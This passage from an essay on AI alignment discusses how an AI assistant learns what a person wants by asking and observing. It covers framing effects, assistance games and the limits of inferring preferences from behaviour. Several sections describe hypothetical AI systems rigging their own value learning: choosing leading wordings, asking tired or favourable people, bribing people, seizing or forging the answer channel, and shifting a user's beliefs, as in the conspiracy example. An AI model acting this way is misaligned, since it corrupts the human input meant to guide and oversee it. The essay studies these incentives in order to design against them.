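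These experiments mostly involve close or unfamiliar choices, so they don't show that people lack settled wants in general. Once the manager knows about the signed contracts, she will want to keep them however the servant phrases the question. The choice about the notes is more like the one about the mug. The servant could ask "May I delete some notes that nobody has opened for three years?" or "May I destroy the only record of your former colleague's project?" Both descriptions are true, but she might say yes only to the first.

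### How much to tell before asking

The two questions about the notes differ in tone and in which facts they give the manager. The first includes the fact that the notes have gone unread, and the second includes the fact that no other record exists. A question with both facts would be fairer, but it would still have to put one first and leave other facts out.

If the servant tells her very little, she may approve deleting the contracts she has forgotten. It could instead mention the contracts, then tell her whose notes are in the folder, that the project's client wrote last month, and that the archive has some spare space. Each fact could change her answer and would bring her closer to the fully informed manager used in an idealization procedure. If the servant continued until she knew everything relevant, it would have carried out the full-information procedure on the real woman, one message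 at a time. This would raise the familiar problem of the order of learning, because what she hears first may affect how she takes the rest.

Informing a real person is still better than imagining what she would say if she were informed. She can object that a fact is beside the point, ask for one the servant left out, or say she has heard enough. Her answer is also her own, even if she is tired and has a deadline. A simulation of her could get any of these responses wrong without anyone noticing.

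But no servant can tell her everything, so it needs a rule for what to include. The obvious rule is to mention the facts that would change her answer. To follow it, the servant has to predict what she would say if she knew each fact, which is the prediction that asking was supposed to replace. A mistake is less dangerous here because the prediction now selects what she hears and no longer decides what happens to the files. But like the choice of an imagined question, the rule is still a hidden idealization choice if the designer can defend it only by saying that she would want to know.

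Medicine has faced a similar question about what doctors must tell patients before asking for consent. An older standard requires a doctor to disclose what responsible doctors customarily disclose. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court instead required doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, or that the doctor should know this particular patient would. The doctor must therefore consider what a patient would care about if she knew the risk existed. Most patients would probably prefer the newer standard, which is some evidence that a little idealization can be worthwhile when deciding what to disclose.

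A designer could avoid that idealization with a fixed list. For example, the firm might require the servant to report every sole copy, every signed document and every file that belongs to someone else. The manager would then learn about the contracts and the notes, but not about the letter from the client, because nobody had thought to put letters from clients on the list.

### The critique of purified preferences

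If the manager says yes to one question and no to another, the servant might treat one answer as a mistake and act on the other. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices this way. They try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without limits on attention, information, reasoning ability or self-control, and use these reconstructed preferences to measure the person's welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends the approach, calls it preference purification.

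Infante and colleagues argue that idealizing what people want relies on an implausible picture of the mind. In this picture, each person has an inner agent that is perfectly rational and has consistent preferences, surrounded by a shell of ordinary psychology that distorts its actions. Economists try to work out what the inner agent prefers, but they have no psychological account of how it reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

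Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited memory, intelligence and self-control, and who knows everything ever published about cake and fruit. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much the fruit would improve his health. But there may be no calculation that determines how to weigh one against the other. If there is none, he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. Removing every error from Joe's thinking would then leave his choice as dependent on the display as before.

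Infante and colleagues accept that the argument has limits. When several energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake, because the prices rank the tariffs independently of what the customer thinks. The manager's case is similar, since she would be approving the deletion of contracts without knowing they were there. But there is no independent standard for choosing between $3.12 and $7.12 as the value of a mug, so although the mismatch suggests that something has gone wrong, it doesn't show which figure to correct.

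Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. When someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each binge, we can infer from these attitudes that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize, but they maintain their objection. A defender can make Hausman's reply more exact by defining purified preferences as those the person would have if her attitudes were made consistent with as little change as possible. This definition concerns the consistency of her attitudes, not how her mind produces her preferences.

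I think the reply works when a person's other attitudes favour one of the conflicting answers. If the manager said last week that she wanted to keep everything about that project, the servant has a reason to distrust her yes to the question about unread notes. The reply doesn't work when none of the person's other attitudes bear on the choice. A version of the student who values the mug at $3.12 throughout and one who values it at $7.12 throughout may be equally close to the actual student. Picking either one adds a preference that the student didn't have.

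Someone acting for another person sometimes has to choose even when that person's answers conflict. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for doctors who are treating an unconscious patient and have only the patient's inconsistent survey answers about risky treatments. The doctors would adjust the answers to fit a standard theory of rational choice. Infante and colleagues accept this if the doctors regard the result as a workable simplification, which the paper calls regularizing the data, and don't claim to have discovered what the patient really preferred. A servant could be equally candid by reporting that the manager gave two answers about the notes and that it followed the second because the designer's rule favours the latest one.

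### When the servant gains from choosing the question

So far, the servant has had to choose a wording but has had no reason to prefer one answer. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong shows how a system that learns its values by asking can acquire such a reason, because it already has some values when it asks. It can often predict the answer, so it may ask someone likely to give the one it prefers, wait until the person is tired, or use ambiguous or leading words. If it has to generalize from examples, it could ask about the lever or the push, depending on which moral judgement it wants to generalize. In extreme cases, it could bribe people or take over the channel that carries their answers.

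Armstrong's calculation concerns an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. The same numbers apply to the office example. Suppose the servant thinks the manager is equally likely to want old project folders archived or deleted. Before the upload, it can archive one folder or delete three, and it assigns a value of 1 to each folder it handles as she wants.

If the servant doesn't ask, it does best by deleting, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks and considers both answers equally likely, it expects to archive one folder or delete three as instructed, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it should ask. But a badly designed servant might judge its future actions by its present uncertainty and count each folder at half its value even after she has answered. Asking would then be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, which is less than 1.5, so the servant wouldn't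 ask.

Correcting this error isn't enough. Suppose the servant has worked out that she would say "archive", but its learning rule changes its values only when it hears her say so. Asking is worth 1, because it would then archive one folder. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values would stay undecided. It therefore avoids asking, even though it knows the answer. If archiving were the quicker job, it would sacrifice something to hear her confirm it.

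Armstrong proposes removing the incentive with a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action may change, on average, the probability the servant gives to any set of values being correct. That is, E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u)) for every action a, where C(u) means that u is the correct set of values. A servant that is certain she would say "archive" must already believe that she wants archiving, so it gains nothing by staying silent. The condition must also hold given any fact the servant might learn. Otherwise a servant that doesn't yet know which job is quicker would avoid hearing "she wants the slower one", because that news lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1 without making either job more likely to be the one she wants.

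Armstrong's condition is hard to meet when the manager's answer depends on how the question is worded. Suppose the servant knows that she will approve deletion under one wording and refuse it under another. Her two answers would give it conflicting beliefs, and it can't already hold both. It could treat the answers as uninformative because it knew both in advance, but then it has no reason to ask. Otherwise, it needs a rule, fixed before it asks, for how much each wording counts. Armstrong's condition requires this rule to be consistent but doesn't specify which wording should count more.

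Armstrong describes a second design, which doesn't need probabilities over values. A compensating term makes the agent expect neither gain nor loss when its values change, so it neither seeks nor resists new instructions. But it would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values, which Armstrong admits may be undesirable.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Five years later, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gave these problems exact definitions. The paper considers an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. The agent's learning process is a rule that takes a complete history of actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible reward function.

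A learning process is riggable if the agent can change, by its choice of actions, the average reward function it expects to end up with. If no course of action can change that average, the process is unriggable. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the probabilities of the reward functions, and the agent's observations only tell it which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

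Here R is a reward function, h is the history, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable.

Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. Whether the child can rig the outcome depends on what it believes about its parents:

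- If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it picks its own career by picking a parent. The process is riggable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the child expects a 50% chance of each career whomever it asks. The process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the career still depends on whom the child asked, so the child isn't discovering a fact that was there beforehand.
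- If the parents are certain to agree, either answer reveals the same fact. The process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues ran this example on a small grid. The agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 with each step. They compared an agent that accepted the first answer it got with one for which the mother's answer was correct whether or not it asked her. The table gives each agent's final score by the mother's standard.

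| What the parents would say | What the first-answer agent does | Its score | Score of the agent that follows the mother's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
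| Certain to agree, equally likely on either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the troubling one for a servant that learns by asking. The agent knows what both parents would say, but if it doesn't ask, its learning rule leaves it half in favour of banking and expecting a score of 4.9.

A riggable agent may even accept a certain loss. Suppose asking the mother takes 1 off the child's score for either career. Asking her is then worse by both standards, but the child would still do it, because it would score 9 that way and only 1 if it asked the father and became a doctor. Unriggable agents don't accept such losses, but they can reverse what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play one side of a chess game and want that side to win, with a coin toss deciding which side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent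 to win. The swap doesn't change the average goal, and the agent makes it because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

The remedy is to tie the reward to something the agent can't affect. If an agent is told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it has an incentive to write the message itself. Forging the message doesn't help if the agent is told to maximize what the person would have written had nobody switched it on, because a forgery is no evidence of what that would have been. The same method prevents the agent from influencing any learning process, provided the designer specifies a default course of action and treats what the agent would have learned from it as correct.

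In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, which made her view the correct one when the parents disagreed. A designer might defend that default by citing the mother's authority, just as the manager's word counts for more than Priya's if the manager is responsible for the folder. A default wording for questions about the notes is harder to defend. The uninfluenceable process requires a fact about what the manager wants that doesn't depend on the servant's question, and the framing experiments suggest that for the notes there may be no such fact. If there isn't, the designer has to supply one by declaring that the manager's reply to a particular question will count. If the only defence of that question is that it would bring out the manager's more considered view, then choosing it is a hidden choice about idealization.

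### Answers that change over time

A person can also give different answers because she has changed her mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Alice can't bind herself if the assistant always follows her latest instruction, but she can't release herself if it always follows her first. She said which instruction should take priority and then withdrew that, so it isn't obvious whether she has settled the question or left it open.

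A designer can have the assistant follow Alice's latest instruction without idealizing what she wants, reasoning that a competent adult has authority over her own dinner. This works for most office orders. But if the assistant also tries to satisfy her future preferences, it has a reason to change them. Soothing her worries about her health may leave her more satisfied than encouraging her for years to eat vegetables. She would then approve of what the assistant did, even though it might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

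Carroll and colleagues model such cases by letting a person's reward function change from one step to the next, partly in response to what the system does. In one example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them. He rates seeing them at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterwards. If doing nothing counts as zero and the system scores each step by Bob's view at the time, n steps of conspiracy content are worth −100 + 100(n − 1). The total is positive when n is more than two, so the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to increase clicks over time have much the same objective.

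Scoring every step by Bob's initial view would protect him if he started out as a sceptic, but would lead the system to keep him a believer if he started out as one. A therapy chatbot built this way could encourage whatever unhealthy patterns of thought its user endorsed on the first day. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this general kind. Some reward influence that seems plainly undesirable, and the others are so cautious that in many settings the best policy under them is to do nothing. The mathematics alone may not identify the right objective, because the same numbers can also fit a situation where the influence looks welcome. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people help friends whose wants change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

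Even an honest question can change the person who answers it, for example by prompting the manager to form a view about the notes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on such effects, called bounded influence. The limit applies to the difference between how a person's preferences develop under the system's policy and how they would have developed under a baseline policy. The system must keep this difference below one threshold at each step and below another over the whole period. If the preferences take the form of probabilities, standard measures of the distance between two distributions can quantify the difference.

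This could restrain the system that shows Bob conspiracy theories, but it works poorly in the office example. When the servant tells the manager about the contracts, her preference switches at once from deletion to keeping. The measure could record no larger or faster change, yet a good servant should bring it about. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that preferences naturally change and focuses especially on changes that leave the person worse off. To distinguish these from helpful changes, the designer needs a view of what is good for the person. Choosing the baseline also takes judgement, because *Constructive Alignment* makes the right one depend on the person's culture and development.

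### Possible remedies

One remedy is to show the manager several wordings together. The servant can tell her that nobody has opened the notes for three years and that they are the only record of the project, then ask what she wants. This at least stops the servant from getting a yes by mentioning only one of these facts.

The statistician Leonard Savage once changed his own preference between two gambles after redescribing them. He was considering two pairs of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first pair, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. His own theory of rational choice ruled out this combination. He then redescribed all four gambles as tickets in one lottery, saw that the two pairs differed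 only in tickets that should not matter, and reversed his second preference. He felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what he did, but find no reason to think that his reasoning led to the uniquely correct answer. A different redescription might have led him to change his first preference instead. Showing the manager several wordings gives them a chance to settle on a view, but which wordings they see, and in what order, may affect that view.

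The servant could instead record her inconsistencies and act only on the preferences that stay the same however the question is worded. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a similar rule for judging welfare, which respects a person's preference between two things if it holds however the choice is presented, and otherwise gives no ranking. Under this rule, the servant would keep the contracts in the manager's folder and delete the superseded drafts, but the rule wouldn't settle what to do with the notes. This seems to me the most honest treatment of her answers, because it doesn't invent a preference for her. But the servant would still need a default for the notes, which would decide what happens to them if she has no time to discuss them.

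Bernheim and Rangel suggested using the rule to settle more cases by discarding choices that people make when they can't attend to information or process it properly. In the office, this would bring idealization back. The manager is answering in a hurry this afternoon, so a designer who discards hurried answers would set aside most of what she says today in favour of what she would say with more time.

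A designer can limit the servant's influence on the answer by fixing the question's wording in advance or choosing it at random from an approved set. The servant then can't pick the wording that gets the convenient reply, although it might still choose when or whether to ask. But if the wording is random and the manager's answer depends on it, chance will decide whether the notes are kept.

She could also set the rules herself. She might tell the servant to mention every sole copy, to ask before noon where possible, to give the case for keeping a file before the case for deleting it, and to follow her latest answer. These settings would no longer be hidden idealization choices, because she would have chosen them. Somebody has to ask her which rules she wants, and the wording of that question may also affect her answer. But she can answer it once for many orders, before she or the servant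 knows which files are at stake, so the servant has less to gain by steering her.

If she wrote the rules down beforehand, nothing the servant does this afternoon can influence them. She will probably want to change them sometimes, however, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A compromise would be to let changes take effect the next day. The servant would then gain nothing on today's order by talking her into a new rule, though it could still gain on tomorrow's.

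## Staying uncertain about what the person wants

A servant that stays uncertain about what its manager wants treats her orders, answers and choices only as evidence. This seems to deal with the problem of wording. If the servant knows that people readily agree to delete "notes that nobody has opened for three years", it can give her yes less weight, but someone has to tell it how much less.

### The assistance game

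The usual formal model of this strategy is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The title refers to an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches a person, assumes that she pursues her goals well, and infers what reward she is pursuing. A robot that adopted that reward as its own would go wrong, because after watching people get coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to them. The older technique also limits the robot to watching, when the person could show it where she keeps the spare coffee and the robot could ask what a button is for.

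An assistance game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and the following parts:

- a set S of states of the world, such as what is in the folder and how full it is
- a set of actions for each player
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) for how likely each next state s′ is, given the present state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible values for a hidden parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants
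- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the same for both players
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each starting state and each value of θ
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which determines how much later rewards count

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from the prior. Only the human sees θ, but both the human and the robot know the prior. In each round, they see the current state and each other's actions, and receive the same reward. Both try to maximize the discounted sum of these rewards.

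Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though neither is programmed to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she works as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, because they are worth 1.04 and one of each would be worth 1. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, expects it to be about 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth only 46.8 to her. If she had instead made one of each, her own items would have been worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understood the hint would have made 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 3.2 more than the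 90 paperclips.

The hint works only if the robot is designed to expect one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares people who simply act with people who act in order to teach, and robots designed to expect one or the other. It proves that a robot that doesn't expect teaching but gets it does better than a robot that expects teaching but doesn't get it. This gives a designer who doesn't know her users a reason to make the robot read less into what they do.

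### How words and choices become evidence

The servant updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. After a history h of the manager's words and choices a₁, a₂ and so on, the probability of each θ is

P(θ | h) ∝ P₀(θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × P(a₂ | s₂, θ) × …

Each factor after the first is the probability that a person who wanted θ would say or do what the manager said or did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players lose nothing if the robot chooses its actions using only the current state and these probabilities. So the servant can use this formula alone to take account of whatever the manager says.

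Suppose the servant starts with a 70% chance that the manager wants the former colleague's notes deleted and a 30% chance that she wants them archived. It asks, and she replies "Just make room." If its designer assumed that 60% of people who wanted deletion would say this, and 20% of people who wanted archiving would, the probability of deletion rises to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.06), or 87.5%. If the designer instead assumed 60% and 50%, because people in a hurry say it almost regardless of what they want, the same reply raises the probability to only about 74%.

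These assumptions make up the servant's error model, which describes how a person's words and choices can differ from what the person wants. The model must cover actions the manager didn't take as well as those she did, because her saying yes is little evidence of what she wants if she would have said yes regardless. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence on the human's whole way of behaving a distinctive feature of assistance games.

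### Learning an objective instead of fixing one

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to devise the assistance game, offers it as a replacement for what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces that model to a long tradition in philosophy and economics that equates intelligence with choosing actions likely to achieve one's objectives. It judges the model unworkable because people can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell argues that a machine which is uncertain about the true objective would be more robust, easier to control and more deferential. (Whether it would stay deferential is a separate dispute.)

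The machine in an assistance game still has one fixed aim, to maximize the human's reward, but its makers leave open what that reward is. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, objects that someone must still write the rules for inferring a person's preferences, and get them right the first time. Those rules must specify how to interpret people who, for example, want something but not its consequences, or who want it under a polite name and oppose it under a rude one.

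Russell replied that writing a rule for finding an answer is real progress. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but a programmer can write an algorithm to find it and prove the algorithm correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doubts that anyone can state such a rule yet.

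A programmer can prove the square root algorithm correct, however, because mathematics defines a square root without mentioning the algorithm. That definition is the kind of independent standard Enoch asks for. There is also such a standard for what the manager wants when she is trying to find a lost file, but perhaps not for what she wants done with the project notes, since she may have no settled view about them.

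### What the designer still supplies

Before the manager says anything, the designer has decided which wants the servant can consider, how likely it thinks each one is, and how it will interpret her behaviour.

The servant can never learn of a want outside the set it starts with, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and a probability of zero stays at zero. A servant that considers only deleting and archiving the notes can't discover that the manager would like to send them to the client. Russell thinks a small error in the set is tolerable. If the prior excludes a person's true preferences but includes others that give them 99.9% of the benefit, the person will probably still do far better than they could alone. Yudkowsky expects a much larger error from any rule that people know how to write. A designer can choose the set without idealizing people by including everything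 they have been known to want, but she does idealize them if she leaves out spite on the grounds that nobody would endorse it on reflection.

The standard game also limits the form a person's wants can take, because θ never changes and ranks every pair of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a sum of rewards for separate moments can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. They also describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure one without political freedom. That person may rank neither option above the other without considering them equal, and a single number for each option can't represent this.

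The prior is easier to defend. If most office managers want old notes deleted, the servant can start from that assumption, as it would under a majoritarian default. This prior is a prediction about what the manager actually wants, and her behaviour can correct it if she turns out to be unusual. Russell relies on this correction when he recommends starting with a weak prior and letting it converge.

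Whether the AI converges to the right answer about what a person wants depends on how it models the person's mistakes. The most common model in AI is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses an option c with probability proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected value to them. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows, they almost always choose the best option. The model treats mistakes as random noise, and whenever β is above zero, worse mistakes are less likely than milder ones.

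Real people err in more regular ways. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model in use, so all of the models are wrong to some degree. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* adds that these models may produce systematic errors on real data. Steinhardt and Evans warn against relying on predictive accuracy to find the right error model, because machine learning is good at predicting the signals it can observe but much less good at identifying the hidden variables behind them.

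### Why behaviour can't separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a formal version of this warning in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an observer who wants to learn a person's reward function but can't read it directly. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Because speaking is an action, the policy can include how the person would answer any question. More observation wouldn't help, because the observer can already predict everything the person would do.

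To explain the policy π, the observer needs a reward function R, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner p, which describes how the person turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

The first result is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. A person who seems to love their children could, as far as behaviour goes, hate them and be extremely bad at acting on it. An observer that has to act on its guess has no safe compromise either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that, whatever the observer does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

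Results of this type usually lose their force once the observer prefers simple explanations, as scientists do. A planner that ignores what people want and still reproduces all their behaviour looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the person yields π as soon as one applies the planner to the reward. A program for the pair is therefore nearly a program for π, and no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself.
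2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π. One combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero for everything. Another has a planner that takes whichever action gives the most immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else. A third reverses both signs, so that the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.
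3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations there are.
4. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image. Define −p as the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its opposite. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. The mirror image fits equally well and costs only two extra minus signs.

The argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as "take the best action" and "reverse the sign" are short. Nobody has precisely defined a reasonable language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their support for this is the amount of detail a sensible explanation must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how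 much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted would have to include the size of each distortion. The mirror-image argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, so even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity fails to distinguish a person's wants from their opposites.

Paul Christiano reached a similar view through a different argument. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any series of observations. Its task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the human wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open. An AI that only has to match a person can copy the table. To do better than the person, it has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Predicting behaviour more accurately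 doesn't help, because a perfect prediction includes the mistakes. He thinks simple models of human error may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### The dieter and the cake

Planners that reverse every want are easy to laugh off. The same difficulty also arises between two explanations that sensible people might both believe.

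Suppose a man's office has cake every Friday. He tells everyone he is on a diet, and he eats the cake on 30% of Fridays. Perhaps he wants to be healthy and sometimes gives in to temptation. Or perhaps he wants the cake, has exaggerated his resolve, and usually refuses it so he won't look foolish. The table also lists the three absurd explanations.

| What he wants | How his behaviour departs from it | What would help him |
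|---|---|---|
| Health | He lapses on 30% of Fridays | Keep the cake out of sight |
| Cake | He overstates his resolve, and refuses on 70% of Fridays to live up to it | Bring him a slice without comment |
| Exactly what he does each Friday | It doesn't | Leave everything as it is |
| The opposite of what he does each Friday | He always gets it wrong | Stop him, whatever he chooses |
| Nothing | His behaviour has nothing to do with wants | Nothing |

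Suppose a servant gives the first two explanations equal probability, ignores the rest, and watches for 100 Fridays. If the person eats cake on 30 of them, that exact record has a probability of 0.3³⁰ × 0.7⁷⁰ under both explanations. Because the two probabilities are equal, the servant still thinks each explanation is 50% likely, and watching for 1,000 Fridays wouldn't change that.

The servant might ask him instead. On Monday, when there is no cake in the building, he says, "Please keep it away from me." If he wants health, the probability that he would say this is perhaps 95%. If he wants cake, the probability depends on how much people in his position misreport what they want. If the designer assumes that people who want cake would make this request only 10% of the time, the probability that he wants health rises from 50% to about 90%. But under the second explanation, he overstates his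 resolve. If the designer therefore assumes that people who want cake would also make the request 95% of the time, the probability that he wants health stays at 50%.

The answer helps only if the servant trusts calm statements more than choices made in front of a cake. Research can't easily measure how often people who really want cake ask others to keep it away, because a psychologist would first have to identify those people by what they say or what they do, and so would already have to decide which to trust.

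More detailed observation can rule out some explanations. If the man refuses cake only when his colleagues are watching, concern for his reputation explains his refusals better than concern for his health. If he refuses just as often when he is alone, he isn't doing it to impress them. But he might be doing it to impress himself, and someone who believes he wants cake can switch to that explanation.

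Trusting the calm statement is a hidden choice to idealize. It changes what the servant does even if the man says the same things and his Fridays go the same way, and the man hasn't settled it. He could tell the servant on Monday to go by what he says on Mondays, but on Friday he might withdraw that, as Alice did when she wanted fast food. A designer who gives Monday priority is appealing to what he would want under better conditions. She will probably say that he thinks more clearly on Mondays and that what he wants when he thinks clearly is what he wants, and many people would agree with her.

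An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer a man's preference about cake without asking him. The model assumes that people choose the better option more often, so if he refuses cake on 70% of Fridays, the AI would infer that he prefers to refuse it. It would infer the opposite if he ate cake on 70% of Fridays, even if he sincerely regretted it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes therefore lead to wrong inferences under this model.

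Even when the model correctly infers which option he prefers, the record doesn't show how strongly he prefers it. If d is how much more he values refusing the cake than eating it, a refusal rate of 70% requires β × d to equal ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. So d is 0.85 if β is 1 and 8.5 if β is 0.1. He lapses 30% of the time, so hiding the cake would gain him 0.25 a week in the first case and 2.5 in the second. If the trouble of hiding it counts as 1, the servant should hide it only in the second case. His other choices could reveal β if he were equally error-prone in all of them, but people usually make more errors when resisting cake than when ordering stationery.

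### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Despite the theorem, the two researchers hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would determine the rest.

Some of these assumptions are harmless. A designer can rule out the man who always does the opposite of what he wants, because wanting something involves some tendency to pursue it. This assumption is only about the meaning of a word, like the convention that "files" are documents, and doesn't require imagining the man calmer or better informed. But it doesn't rule out either of the first two rows of the table, because each describes a man who sometimes pursues what he wants. To choose between them, the designer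 needs a stronger assumption about which of his moods reflects what he wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose finding such assumptions systematically through resource rationality, which explains apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. People act from habit, for example, because planning everything afresh would take too much effort. A designer can build this in by giving higher probability to explanations in which a person thinks for a limited time and represents the problem simply. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues did something similar in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They modeled people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again, so their program can infer a person's goal even when the attempt fails.

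Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. It does give a servant a reason to doubt that anyone always chooses the worst option. But Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and were sceptical, because it seemed extremely difficult to carry out and assumed that people's goals were roughly those of evolution. The second objection applies only to versions that explain biases by the conditions in which people evolved.

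For the dieter, resource rationality gives more weight to what he decides after longer thought, so it favours his Monday decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that his preferences correspond to how he would act if he were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". A designer who uses this approach may well serve the man better than one who counts Fridays, but she is still idealizing him, even if the procedure is a forgiving one.

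Another reply is that a servant can use several types of evidence. Researchers have extended Boltzmann rationality beyond actions to comparisons between options, reward functions that people write down, and ordinary speech. Someone who refuses cake most weeks, praises a colleague's weight loss and asks for the fruit bowl to be moved closer has given several clues that point the same way. Combining clues that agree makes the servant less dependent on any one assumption. But when clues conflict, the servant has to decide how reliable each type is, since each has its own β. Combining what the dieter says with what he does therefore requires ranking the two by reliability, and that ranking was already in dispute.

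The servant could also be uncertain about the error model. Suppose it thinks a man who wants cake is equally likely to make Monday's request 10% of the time or 95% of the time. On average, it expects such a man to make the request 52.5% of the time, so hearing it raises the probability that he wants health to about 64%, rather than the 90% it would have reached if it had assumed only the 10% figure. It may now look for an action that is acceptable either way, such as moving the cake to a kitchen down the hall, where he can still get it if he wants it. This helps because a servant that admits two readings of a person is less likely to impose one of them. But the 64% depends on the equal weights the designer gave the two error models, and Fridays don't change those weights, just as they didn't change the original 50%.

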